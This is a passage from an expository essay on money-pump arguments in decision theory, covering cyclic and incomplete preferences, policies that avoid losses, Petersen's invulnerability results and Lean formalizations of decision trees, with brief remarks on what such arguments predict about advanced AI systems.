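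The shorter pump also needs weaker assumptions. In the pump with repeated offers, the agent has to predict what it would do after a refusal that is irrational by backward induction. An agent that had just acted irrationally might well expect to do so again, and if it expects certain mistakes, refusing the first offer becomes the better choice. In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that is rational by backward induction ends the trading, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can argue by contradiction. If a rational agent could decline the first two offers, it would take C at the third. But foreseeing C, it should have taken B at the second, so it can't rationally decline both. If declining the first offer is rational, then, the agent will take B at the second, and foreseeing B, it should have taken A− at the first. Declining the first offer is therefore irrational. This argument only requires the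 agent to stay rational, and expect to stay rational, at choices it can reach without a mistake.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Naive choice means choosing without predicting one's later choices, and it comes in two versions. Gustafsson calls an agent myopic if it treats each choice as its last, and reserves "naive" for an agent that picks the best plan still available and starts on it without checking whether it will finish.

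The planner needs a rule for choosing among several options at once, because in a cycle every option is worse than some other. Gustafsson lets the planner reject X only if some available Y is preferred both to X and to everything that X is preferred to. In the simple pump, this rule rejects A−, since A is preferred to A− and to B, but it permits A, B and C. The agent may therefore plan to get B and accept two swaps. By the third offer, A is no longer available, and the agent pays for A− after all.

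A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. At each choice, it predicts what it would do at every later one and picks the branch whose predicted outcome it prefers. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out, including steps it would not otherwise take. If it selects the plan by the rule in the previous paragraph, it does not end with A− in any of the three trees.

| Tree | Myopic agent ends with | Sophisticated agent ends with | Resolute agent ends with |
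|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pump | A− | C | A, B or C |
| Upfront Money Pump | C | A− | A, B or C |
| Pump with repeated offers | A− | A− | A, B or C |

The myopic agent does well in the Upfront Money Pump because it sees no reason to swap A for A− or B, and then gets C for free.

### A formal statement

An author could write the sophisticated version in Lean like this, with `P x y` for "the agent prefers x to y":

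```lean
inductive DTree (O : Type)
  | stop  : O → DTree O
  | offer : DTree O → DTree O → DTree O   -- accept, decline

variable {O : Type}

def keep : DTree O → O                    -- decline every offer
  | .stop x => x
  | .offer _ d => keep d

def foresee (P : O → O → Prop) [DecidableRel P] : DTree O → O
  | .stop x => x
  | .offer a d =>
      if P (foresee P a) (foresee P d) then foresee P a else foresee P d

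def Pumped (P : O → O → Prop) [DecidableRel P]
    (sour : O → O) (t : DTree O) : Prop :=
  foresee P t = sour (keep t) ∧ P (keep t) (sour (keep t))

theorem upfront_pump (P : O → O → Prop) [DecidableRel P]
    (sour : O → O) (A B C : O)
    (fee : P A (sour A)) (small : P (sour A) B)
    (hBC : P B C) (hCA : P C A) :
    ∃ t : DTree O, keep t = A ∧ Pumped P sour t
```

The proof supplies the tree from the table and unfolds the definitions. Gustafsson lists six principles behind his argument, and only some of them appear as hypotheses.

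| Gustafsson's principle | Where it is in the Lean version |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | The definition of `foresee`, which applies it at every node |
| Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach | `foresee` receives the remaining tree and nothing about the past |
| If the agent prefers X to Y, some souring of X is still better than Y | The hypothesis `small`, for A and B only |
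| The agent could really face such a tree | `DTree O` allows any outcome at the end of any path |
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free | Outside the theorem |
| Preferences are irrational everywhere if they force a violation of rationality in one possible situation | Outside the theorem |

Separability is the easiest to miss because it is encoded in a function's type. A forum question titled *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* rightly objects that the simple pump's agent ignores the full tree. The agent in `upfront_pump` considers the whole remaining tree, but its past can't affect what it does next. Modeling a resolute agent would require passing the plan along as an extra argument.

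The fee is also easy to get wrong. Suppose a theorem assumes that the agent prefers every outcome to its soured version, and that whenever the agent prefers x to y, the agent also prefers the soured version of x to y. If y is the soured version of x, the agent must then prefer y to itself. If the theorem also assumes that nobody prefers an outcome to itself, no agent satisfies its hypotheses, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

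Gustafsson avoids this by letting the souring depend on both X and Y. He notes that even his version excludes agents that care only about discrete things, such as whole cents, and for them he substitutes a lottery in which the agent pays the fee only with some probability. The code also doesn't require `sour A` to be a version of A, since any outcome between A and B in the agent's preferences would do. An author who wants to say that the agent pays should make each outcome a pair of a good and a sum of money, and let `sour` subtract from the money.

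The same definitions give an exact result without any fees:

```lean
theorem no_loss_iff_acyclic (P : O → O → Prop) [DecidableRel P] :
    (∀ t : DTree O, ¬ P (keep t) (foresee P t)) ↔
    ∀ x, ¬ Relation.TransGen P x x
```

The right-hand side rules out any chain of preferences from an outcome back to itself. In one direction, the proof uses the fact that the agent accepts an offer only if it prefers where accepting leads to where declining leads. A chain of preferences therefore runs from its final outcome down to the one it would have kept, unless they are the same. If it preferred the one it would have kept, the chain would close into a cycle. In the other direction, suppose the agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, which it prefers to X₁. If it holds X₁ and is offered X₂, …, Xₙ in that order, it takes X₂, although it prefers X₁. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent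 can rank every pair, which matters for preferential gaps.

*Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (Le Roux 2007) already formalizes a closely related result in Coq, now called Rocq. It defines finite game trees with any number of players and arbitrary preference relations. Its main theorem is that every such game has a Nash equilibrium if and only if the preferences are acyclic. With one player, a plan is an equilibrium if no other plan leads to an outcome the player prefers. An agent with the professor's cycle has no equilibrium even in a single choice among A, B and C, so the missing equilibrium reveals the cycle without any payments.

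Le Roux's development is still the best one to borrow from. Each node in its trees has a first branch and a list of further ones, which guarantees at least one option. Coq's automatically generated induction principle was too weak for trees containing lists, so Le Roux had to write one by hand. Two-way offers avoid this problem because they don't need lists of branches. The work was published under a different title, *Acyclic Preferences and Existence of Sequential Nash Equilibria* (2009).

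### What moving "there is a tree" does

In `upfront_pump`, "there is a tree" comes after the agent's preferences, so the exploiter can design the tree for that agent. If it came before `P`, with A, B, C and the fee fixed, one tree would have to work against every agent with a cycle on those options. The three-offer tree works against all such agents whose cycle runs in the expected direction. An agent with the reverse cycle, A over C, C over B and B over A, would turn down A− and take B for free.

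A fourth offer fixes this. The exploiter offers A−, then B, then C, then B again. The first agent would keep A at the last offer, so it would take C at the third and B at the second, and it takes A− at the first. The second agent would take B at the last offer and C at the third. It would therefore decline B at the second to get C, and it takes A− at the first because it prefers A− to C. So the stronger theorem is also true, provided the fee is small enough for both agents, and with this tree the exploiter doesn't need to know which way the cycle runs.

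Moving "there is a tree" in front of A, B and C as well makes the claim too strong. A finite tree contains finitely many outcomes, so if there are infinitely many outcomes overall, an agent can have cyclic preferences among those outside the tree and sensible preferences about everything in it.

The theorem must specify where the choice rule comes in the order of quantifiers. "For every choice rule there is a tree that pumps the agent" is false because no tree pumps the resolute agent. If the theorem covers only myopic and sophisticated agents, the pump with repeated offers works on both with a single tree, but the argument that sophisticated agents should fall for it requires the stronger assumption about predicting one's choices after a mistake.

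### A version that restates acyclicity

Some versions of the money-pump theorem do not use a decision tree. The blog post *Money pumping* defines a money pump as a series of trades that returns the agent to where it started, where every trade is advantageous or indifferent and at least one is advantageous. It proves that an agent with complete preferences is immune if and only if those preferences are transitive. The proof takes two sentences because such a series is a cycle of preferences, at least one of which is strict.

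Such a theorem is correct, but it doesn't model trading, so it doesn't show that an agent with cyclic preferences would make the trades. According to the post's closing note, an agent can look ahead, see the pump coming and compensate. If the definition of exploitation mentions only a preference relation, with no tree or choice rule, the theorem is probably of this kind.

### Intransitive preferences without a strict cycle

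Transitivity also rules out some preferences that contain no strict cycle. Suppose someone with a sweet tooth can taste the difference between one and three lumps of sugar in coffee, but can't tell two lumps from either. Call three lumps A, one lump B and two lumps C. This person prefers A to B and is indifferent between the other pairs.

Whether the Upfront Money Pump works on them depends on what they do when indifferent. A person who accepts when indifferent would take C at the third offer and B at the second, and so pays for A− at the first. A person who declines when indifferent keeps A, and `foresee` breaks ties this way. Le Roux found the same sensitivity in Coq. Unless the players can rank all the outcomes, backward induction may fail to give an equilibrium even when one exists. An earlier Coq development, *Non-Determinism and Nash Equilibria for Sequential Game over Partial Order*,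 lets backward induction return several options instead of picking one.

One way to break the ties is to sour an option and assume that if the drinker is indifferent between X and Y, they should prefer X to a soured Y. But this assumption is a special case of transitivity, so an opponent of transitivity can reject it. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar.

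Gustafsson proposed a better way in 2010, using lotteries. Spin a wheel with three colors and let the color determine the coffee:

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

G₁ is better than G₂ on red and just as good on the other colors. G₂ is better than G₃ on green, and G₃ is better than G₁ on blue, again with ties elsewhere. By a dominance principle, the drinker should prefer a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in some possible event. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works on them.

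The Lean theorem already covers this case, because its outcomes can be of any type, including gambles. The new hypothesis is dominance, with `R` for "at least as good as" among coffees and `P` for strict preference among gambles:

```lean
(dom : ∀ f g : Fin 3 → O,
    (∀ i, R (f i) (g i)) → (∃ i, ¬ R (g i) (f i)) → P f g)
```

The hypothesis about the small fee then concerns gambles as well.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, raised two objections. The first is that the odds must be the agent's own. A drinker who thinks the wheel can't land on red is indifferent between G₁ and G₂, so the cycle disappears. `dom` relies on the unstated assumption that the agent considers all three events possible.

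Mongin's second objection is that preferences may depend on which event occurs. In the example, a climber will be in excellent, mediocre or fair shape next year. In excellent shape, the climber would find three mountains equally dull, and in mediocre shape, equally horrendous. The climber prefers one mountain to another only in fair shape, and only if their heights are far enough apart. If the climber's shape determines the outcomes of the gambles, there is only one strict preference in all, and no cycle can form.

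The natural reply is to use the colored wheel instead. Mongin answers that each color still leaves the climber's shape uncertain, so no definite preference goes with it. That seems too strong, because if the wheel has nothing to do with the climber's shape, learning the color shouldn't change the climber's initial preferences. But the dominance principle then has to hold for events that leave something uncertain, which is a stronger assumption than dominance between fully described outcomes. In Lean, `R` has no argument for the event, so its type already rules out preferences that vary with the event.

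### Refusing to trade

Frederic Schick objected to the simple pump that the agent can see what is happening and refuse to trade. Refusing is difficult in the Upfront Money Pump, because the agent has to refuse three times to keep A, and the third time it would be turning down C, which it prefers to A. If it expects to accept a later offer, refusing the first only gets it B, which is worse than A−.

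Arif Ahmed proposed a more principled kind of refusal, called self-regulation. The agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list. It would not have picked A−, so it turns down the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the argument by contradiction applies to this agent too, and he also designed a pump for it. The agent holds an equal chance of A, B or C and can pay one fee now to keep that gamble and end the trading. If it doesn't, it will learn which option it has and can then swap it for the one it prefers, for two fees. It would swap in every case, so waiting gives it the same equal chances minus two fees. It would not have picked the gamble minus one fee or minus two fees from the full list, so self-regulation can't help, and the agent pays the single fee.

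Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, considers Gustafsson's 2013 version of the argument, which involves no trades that the agent could refuse. Offered A, B and C together, an agent with cyclic preferences regrets whatever it picks. Levy objects that preferences between pairs don't determine preferences among three options. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying home to Rome, but he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would look cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Offered all three, Maurice can choose Rome without regret.

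The Upfront Money Pump needs only pairwise comparisons, but it assumes that they stay the same whatever else is in the tree. Giving `P` the set of available options as an extra argument would remove this assumption, but the proof of `upfront_pump` would then fail. Gustafsson would instead describe the outcomes more finely, so that staying home out of cowardice and staying home to rest are different outcomes. If every difference in the menu made outcomes distinct, nobody could ever have cyclic preferences, so he separates two outcomes only if a rational agent could fail to be indifferent between them. This criterion brings a substantive view about what is worth caring about into a supposedly formal argument.

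### Sticking to a plan

Resolute choice is the most serious objection, because a resolute agent can plan to decline every offer and so keep A for free. Gustafsson replies by asking what happens at the third offer, where the agent planned to keep A but prefers C.

- It might keep A while preferring C, all things considered. Gustafsson calls this irrational, because the reasons for the plan no longer apply.
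- It might change its preferences when it adopts the plan. Then it escapes by giving up the cycle, which is what the money-pump argument recommends.
- It might make itself unable to deviate. That ability is an extra option and belongs in the tree, where the exploiter can make it too expensive to use.
- It might care about keeping to its plans, or about not being a victim. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about either for its own sake, since by the third offer the plan is history.

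He also considers an agent that keeps to a plan only while it has no preference for deviating. The Upfront Money Pump still works against this agent, though its policy becomes important for preferential gaps.

The second and third replies are convincing. The first and fourth assume that an agent should judge each choice only by what lies ahead, which defenders of resolute choice deny. They can point out that an agent that sticks to a plan of keeping A does better, by its initial preferences, than one that pays for A−. Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He holds that a resolute agent can't be exploited, but that rationality applies to each action separately and doesn't require resoluteness. If rationality merely permits resoluteness, some rational agents with cyclic preferences never pay. A proof of `upfront_pump` can't settle the question, because the definition of `foresee` includes separability.

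### Endless offers

If the offers never stop, even sensible preferences seem to lead to a loss. Suppose an agent holds A, and an exploiter offers it a little money, then a little more, and so on forever. The agent can stop at any point and keep its winnings. Each offer looks worth accepting, but an agent that accepts them all must return its winnings and pay a fee, so it ends with A−. Critics conclude that money-pump arguments prove too much.

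Gustafsson replies that foresight helps here as well. If the agent were rationally required to accept every offer, accepting the first would lead to A− and declining it would leave A, so the agent should decline. It therefore can't be rationally required to accept every offer. A more cautious form of backward induction, which rejects an option if it could rationally lead to something worse than any rational result of the alternative, shows that accepting every offer isn't rationally permitted either. When to stop is a harder question, because every stopping point is worse than the next one, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer.

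This affects how an author should define exploitation. If an agent counts as irrational whenever it could have done better, then every agent in this tree is irrational, whatever it prefers. `Pumped` compares the result only with declining everything, so an agent that stops at any point does not count as pumped.

The type `DTree` contains only finite trees, so `upfront_pump` and `no_loss_iff_acyclic` don't apply to endless offers. Infinite games can be formalized in Lean. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2026) defines a general class of them and proves a deep theorem about which player can force a win. Treating the endless pump would still require replacing `foresee`, because backward induction starts from the last choice and an endless pump has no last choice.

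## Money pumps for completeness: gaps in preference and policies that avoid loss

An agent violates completeness when it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, and it can do so without having cyclic preferences. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. If nothing forces an agent to have complete preferences, those arguments rest on an unsupported premise.

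### How a gap differs from indifference

*There are no coherence theorems* uses two examples to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. An agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills if it prefers neither but would prefer whichever pot received an eleventh bill. It has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album if it prefers neither and would still prefer neither if a dollar were added to the egg.

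A single choice can't distinguish indifference from a gap in preference, because the agent has to take something and might toss a coin in either case. To tell them apart, one has to improve or worsen an option slightly and see whether that settles the choice.

Gustafsson relies on this test because completeness would otherwise have no practical content. Relabeling all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps would not make it easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. He also assumes, as a substantive claim about rationality, that the gap survives some souring of the other.

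The strict preference relation `P` was enough to describe cycles, but it can't distinguish indifference from a gap in preference. The drinker who prefers three lumps of sugar to one, and is indifferent between two lumps and either, has the same strict preferences as an agent with gaps instead of indifference. To state completeness, an author has to start from a relation `R` for "at least as good as" and define `P x y` as `R x y ∧ ¬ R y x`. Completeness is then `∀ x y, R x y ∨ R y x`, and a gap is a pair for which neither `R x y` nor `R y x` holds.

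### Two permitted swaps

Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. It holds A+ and knows it will be offered a swap of A+ for B and, if it accepts, a swap of B for A. Its preferences don't rule out either swap. If it makes both, it ends with A when it could have kept A+.

Thornley credits this pump to Ruth Chang. Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump and concedes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may stop at B. An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it faces a gap would lose its dollar a quarter of the time.

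### Gustafsson's argument for a forced loss

Gustafsson argues that making both swaps is irrational, because the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. If its beliefs and preferences are not at fault, at least one of the swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second, because under Decision-Tree Separability only the options still available matter, and A+ is no longer available. So the first swap is irrational. He adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent would have stopped at B.

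A rational agent would therefore keep A+ in this tree. But Gustafsson shows that the same caution makes the agent lose in another tree, the Precaution Money Pump. Let A− and B− be the egg and the album, each with a one-dollar fee, and suppose the agent has a preference gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album. The agent again holds A+, and trading ends once it accepts an offer.

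| Offer | Accepting gives | Declining may lead to | What the cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A− or B | accepts, because declining risks A− and can't lead to anything it prefers to A |
| Second | A− | B | may do either |
| Third | B | B− or A+ | accepts, because declining risks B− and can't lead to anything it prefers to B |
| Fourth | B− | A+ | may do either |

Reasoning from the bottom row up, the agent accepts A at the first offer, although it could have kept A+ by declining every offer. This pump forces the loss, so Gustafsson concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational.

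The caution looks like the weakest step. If the agent knows that it always breaks ties in favor of what it already holds, it knows that it would never take B− at the fourth offer. Yet according to the argument, it settles for B at the third offer to guard against taking B− at the fourth. Gustafsson replies that the argument makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do. In his view, the objection works only if it would be irrational for the agent to break its tie-breaking rule, which separability rules out.

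### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that the agent remember what it has turned down and never choose anything worse than one of those options. In the tree with two swaps, an agent that has given up A+ for B will then refuse A, so it ends with A+ or B. Keeping B is consistent with its preferences because it has a preferential gap between B and A. In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent won't take A− after declining A, or B− after declining B. It can foresee that declining the first offer leads to B or A+, so it has no reason to pay a dollar for safety.

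Thornley also argues that the policy never makes the agent choose against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades it will face, and can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y. This forces a choice against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options were worse than X and it would have taken X.

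The proof fails without transitivity. If the agent has a gap between X and Z, it might turn down X hoping to get Z, and then find that the policy forbids Y, which it prefers to Z.

Gustafsson's objection to sticking with a plan applies here. At the fourth offer of his pump, the only reason not to have planned on B− was that B was available and better, and B is now gone. There may be nothing wrong with taking B−, then, but there is nothing wrong with refusing it either. Gustafsson grants that a policy of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to deviate violates separability only if rationality requires the policy. His conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas Thornley wants to know what advanced AI systems will do. If a system can avoid losses with a policy that never goes against its preferences, the threat of losses gives little reason to predict that its preferences will be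 complete.

One critic of *there are no coherence theorems* objected that the title is plainly wrong, because the theorems Thornley lists are real and concern a kind of coherence. This objection is mostly about the word "coherence". The critic also found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly capable, economically useful system without it. That challenge is fair, because the existence of a policy that protects an agent with incomplete preferences from loss doesn't show that anybody would build such an agent or that training would produce one.

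### Both claims as theorems

With the decision trees from the transitivity pumps, an author could state the permissive pump like this:

```lean
def May (P : O → O → Prop) : DTree O → O → Prop
  | .stop x, z => z = x
  | .offer a d, z =>
      (May P a z ∧ ∃ x, May P a x ∧ ∀ y, May P d y → ¬ P y x) ∨
      (May P d z ∧ ∃ y, May P d y ∧ ∀ x, May P a x → ¬ P x y)

theorem gap_pump (P : O → O → Prop) (A' A B : O)
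    (better : P A' A) (h₁ : ¬ P A B) (h₂ : ¬ P B A) (h₃ : ¬ P A' B) :
    ∃ t z, May P t z ∧ P (keep t) z
```

`A'` stands for A+. `May P t z` means that the agent can reach `z` through choices that are each permitted. The agent may enter a branch if that branch has a permitted outcome `x` and the agent prefers no permitted outcome of the other branch to `x`. In the example, it may accept the first swap because it could then end with B, and it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It may then accept the second swap because it doesn't prefer B to A. So it may end with A, even though it prefers A+ and would have kept A+ by declining the first swap.

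Thornley's policy needs an extra argument for the agent's memory:

```lean
def outs : DTree O → List O               -- every outcome in the tree
  | .stop x => [x]
  | .offer a d => outs a ++ outs d

def Follow (P : O → O → Prop) : List O → DTree O → O → Prop
  | past, .stop x, z => z = x ∧ ∀ y ∈ past, ¬ P y x
  | past, .offer a d, z =>
      Follow P (outs d ++ past) a z ∨ Follow P (outs a ++ past) d z

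theorem safe_policy (P : O → O → Prop)
    (acyc : ∀ x, ¬ Relation.TransGen P x x) (t : DTree O) :
    (∃ z, Follow P [] t z) ∧
    ∀ z, Follow P [] t z → ∀ y ∈ outs t, ¬ P y z
```

Whenever the agent takes one branch, every outcome on the other joins the list `past`. When the agent stops, `past` contains every other outcome in the tree, so the policy allows exactly those outcomes to which the agent prefers no other in the tree. At least one such outcome exists, because moving repeatedly from any outcome to one the agent prefers never returns to an earlier outcome if there are no cycles, and so must stop in a finite tree. Acyclicity is enough here, whereas Thornley needed transitivity, because `Follow` takes the whole tree into account from the start.

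In the example, `Follow` allows A+ and B but rejects A, because A+ is on the list by then. The same preferences satisfy the hypotheses of both theorems, so both a pump and a safe policy exist for this agent.

The next table compares four rules on three trees. In the third tree, the agent holds A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+.

| Rule | Two swaps, from A+ | Precaution Money Pump | Two swaps, from A |
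|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only if the predicted result is preferred (`foresee`) | A+ | A+ | A |
| Any permitted choice (`May`) | A+, B or A | A+, B or B− | A+ or B |
| Gustafsson's cautious backward induction | A+ | A | A+ or B |
| Thornley's policy (`Follow`) | A+ or B | A+ or B | A+ or B |

Each of the first three rules can lead to an outcome worse than another in the same tree. `foresee` never leaves the agent worse off than declining everything, as `no_loss_iff_acyclic` guarantees, but it misses a free dollar in the last tree. `Follow` avoids this because `outs` counts outcomes the agent could have reached but never held. If "turned down" covered only offers the agent had explicitly refused, the policy would allow the agent to keep A in that tree.

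The two theorems differ because of several choices in the definitions. `Follow` takes the past as an argument and `May` doesn't, so someone who thinks the past is irrelevant to rational choice will regard `Follow` as an arbitrary habit. Also, `gap_pump` shows only that the agent is permitted to lose. Predicting that it will actually lose requires a further premise, for instance that it sometimes takes each permitted option.

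The order of the quantifiers matters too. `gap_pump` shows that there is a tree in which an agent without memory may lose, while `safe_policy` covers every finite tree. A theorem that contradicted `safe_policy` would have to show that for every policy there is a tree in which it loses, which is much stronger than `gap_pump`.

Finally, `Follow` requires knowing the tree in advance. An agent that learns of offers only as they arrive can still refuse A if it remembers giving up A+. But if it holds A and doesn't know that B leads to A+, it may decline B and miss the dollar. Thornley has since become less sure that it is reasonable to assume advance knowledge of the trades when predicting what advanced AI systems will do.

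### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a more general result that includes chance events. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, opportunistic if it never permits itself a sure loss or a missed sure gain, and invulnerable if it is both.

Petersen assumes that preferences are Suzumura consistent, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. It requires that if X₁ is at least as good as X₂, X₂ at least as good as X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, then the agent doesn't strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) introduced Strong Maximality, the choice rule that Petersen builds on. The agent first discards every option that is worse than another, then discards anything it considers exactly as good as a discarded option. Suppose it prefers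 X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a gap between X and Z. `Follow` would allow Z, but Strong Maximality doesn't. Bradley proves that the rule always leaves something to choose if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan if it passes Bradley's test now and no other plan that passes was better at an earlier point. After the agent swaps A+ for B, both B and A meet the first condition, but A fails the second because the agent could have kept A+.

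Petersen proves several versions, all for finite trees:

- If there are no chance events, a Suzumura-consistent agent that considers only the current choice and uses Strong Maximality is unexploitable. It may still make both swaps and end with A.
- If there are no chance events, an agent using Petersen's rule ends with an outcome that passes Bradley's test on the whole tree, whether it chooses naively or by backward induction. Backward induction with Bradley's rule alone doesn't guarantee this.
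- With chance events, a naive agent using Petersen's rule never comes to reject a plan it accepted earlier, or to accept a continuation it would earlier have rejected. This version assumes that the agent values a plan by averaging over the ways chance may turn out, that its preferences between plans don't change along the way, and that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
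- With backward induction, the last of those three assumptions is unnecessary.

For resolute agents, Petersen considers the result immediate, because they never carry out a plan that was worse from an earlier point of view.

The theorem depends heavily on the averaging assumption, which comes from representing the agent by a set of utility functions, with one option preferred to another if its expected value is higher on all of them. Petersen also restricts the analysis to agents with precise probabilities. For formalizing the theorem, the revised paper he links to is a better starting point than the post, because it has the precise statements and most of the proofs, and he notes that he didn't update most of the post to match it.

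### Subagents with vetoes

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth had defended the opposite view four years earlier. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two, so pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to A+, A and B.

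The pair turns down every swap from mushroom to anchovy and every swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose a fair coin determines which of the two swaps they are offered. With both vetoes in place, they have an even chance of ending with mushroom or anchovy. If each gives up one veto, they have an even chance of ending with anchovy or pepperoni. Both gain, because the chance of anchovy is the same and pepperoni has replaced mushroom.

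If the offers are not equally likely, they can randomize. Suppose the offer to swap mushroom for anchovy comes a quarter of the time and the other offer comes the rest of the time. They always accept the first and accept the second with probability 1/3. They still end with anchovy three-quarters of the time, but otherwise get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such preferences has an incentive to commit to more complete ones, and that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing utility.

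They acknowledge as weak points that the subagents ignore the future when trading but consider it when signing the contract, and that the subagents have to agree on how likely each offer is. Petersen and Thornley also object that the argument tests only the rule of refusing every swap the agent doesn't strictly prefer. Other rules avoid the loss that this one causes.

In the coin example, the agent can keep what it has or swap on heads, and likewise on tails, so it has four plans:

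| Heads: holds A, offered B | Tails: holds B, offered A+ | By Petersen's averaging assumption |
|---|---|---|
| keeps A | keeps B | worse than swapping both times |
| keeps A | takes A+ | permitted |
| takes B | keeps B | permitted |
| takes B | takes A+ | permitted |

Only the plan that uses both vetoes fails, because swapping both times has a higher average for any utility function that gives A+ a higher value than A. This supports Petersen and Thornley's objection, since the agent can avoid the loss without first completing its preferences.

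But ruling out the two vetoes requires a principle about gambles. Keeping both times gives the agent A on heads and B on tails, while swapping gives it B on heads and A+ on tails. The agent has a preference gap between A and B and between B and A+, so keeping never gives it a worse outcome than swapping would have on the same side of the coin. Philosophers call such cases opaque sweetening. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that the agent should still prefer to swap, because swapping gives it the same chance of B and replaces its chance of A with an equal chance of A+, which it prefers to A.

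*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it forbids preferring one option to another that never does worse. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, even when a cent is added to either, and a fair coin decides which it gets. Option G gives A on heads and B on tails. Option H swaps the two prizes and adds a cent to each. Option K gives A plus a cent on heads and B on tails. The agent should prefer H to K, because the chances are the same and H adds a cent to B. It should prefer K to G, because K is better on heads and the same on tails. Transitivity then requires it to prefer H to G, but the theory forbids this because G never does worse than H. The paper also holds that incomplete preferences are already open to money pumps, but that the money pump for transitivity is more serious.

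### Does the agent act as if its preferences were complete?

In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The coin example supports this. Keeping A and taking A+ fits an agent that ranks both versions of the egg above the album. Taking B and keeping B fits one that ranks the album above both versions, and swapping both times fits one that ranks the album between them. The forbidden plan would require A to be at least as good as B and B at least as good as A+, which no completion of the agent's preferences allows.

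Petersen replies by distinguishing what the agent does from what its preferences require. If a mule that can't compare hay with water starts toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could just as well have gone to the water. An agent that picks B from A+, A and B today might pick A+ from the same options tomorrow.

Such repeated choices can reveal the gap in preference. Suppose the agent sometimes picks A and sometimes B when those are the only options, but when A+ is added it sometimes picks B and never A. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids this pattern. It requires that if A is an acceptable choice when B is available, then A is acceptable whenever both are available and B is acceptable. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that Eliaz and Ok weakened this axiom in 2006 to allow for incomplete preferences. In the 2026 paper's experimental data,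 departures from completeness and transitivity appear together, so the hypothesis `acyc` also needs checking for real agents.

Another commenter replied to Petersen that if complete preferences could always have produced the behavior, one may as well build the agent with complete preferences. Whether that is right depends on what one wants the preference gap to do. Wentworth's description is accurate for a single run in a known tree without chance events, since any unbeaten outcome is the favorite of some agent whose complete preferences extend the original ones. But one can't use the description to predict which unbeaten outcome the agent will reach, or what it will do in a new tree.

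Unexpected offers are a harder case, because an agent that avoids everything worse than what it gave up may have fewer and fewer permitted options. Petersen calls this trammelling. He proves that it doesn't happen in trees without chance events if the unexpected choices involve no new outcomes. If new outcomes do appear, he limits it by sorting outcomes into classes, so that two outcomes are comparable exactly when they are in the same class. The choice is then sure to stay arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. In the example, the classes are {A+, A} and {B}, and the choice stays arbitrary between A+ and B.

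This limit assumes that comparability is transitive, which often fails for ordinary preference gaps. The agent can't compare the egg with the album, but it would surely prefer the album plus a million dollars to either. Both are then comparable to the album plus the money but not to each other, so the classes don't exist. The assumption fits artificial cases better. For example, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

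One can always keep the claim that the agent maximizes utility by letting utility depend on the agent's whole history. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can depend on an agent's actions as well as the resources it ends up with. An agent following Thornley's policy maximizes a function that gives 1 to histories that obey the policy and 0 to all others. But such a function exists for any policy, so this version of the claim implies nothing about what the agent will do.

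With lotteries, even a single choice can be inconsistent with every completion of an agent's preferences. Suppose two utility functions represent the agent's preferences. X scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.4 on both. The agent doesn't prefer X or Y to Z, so it may choose Z. But on any weighted average of the two functions, X or Y scores at least 0.5, so no expected-utility maximizer whose preferences extend the agent's would choose Z.

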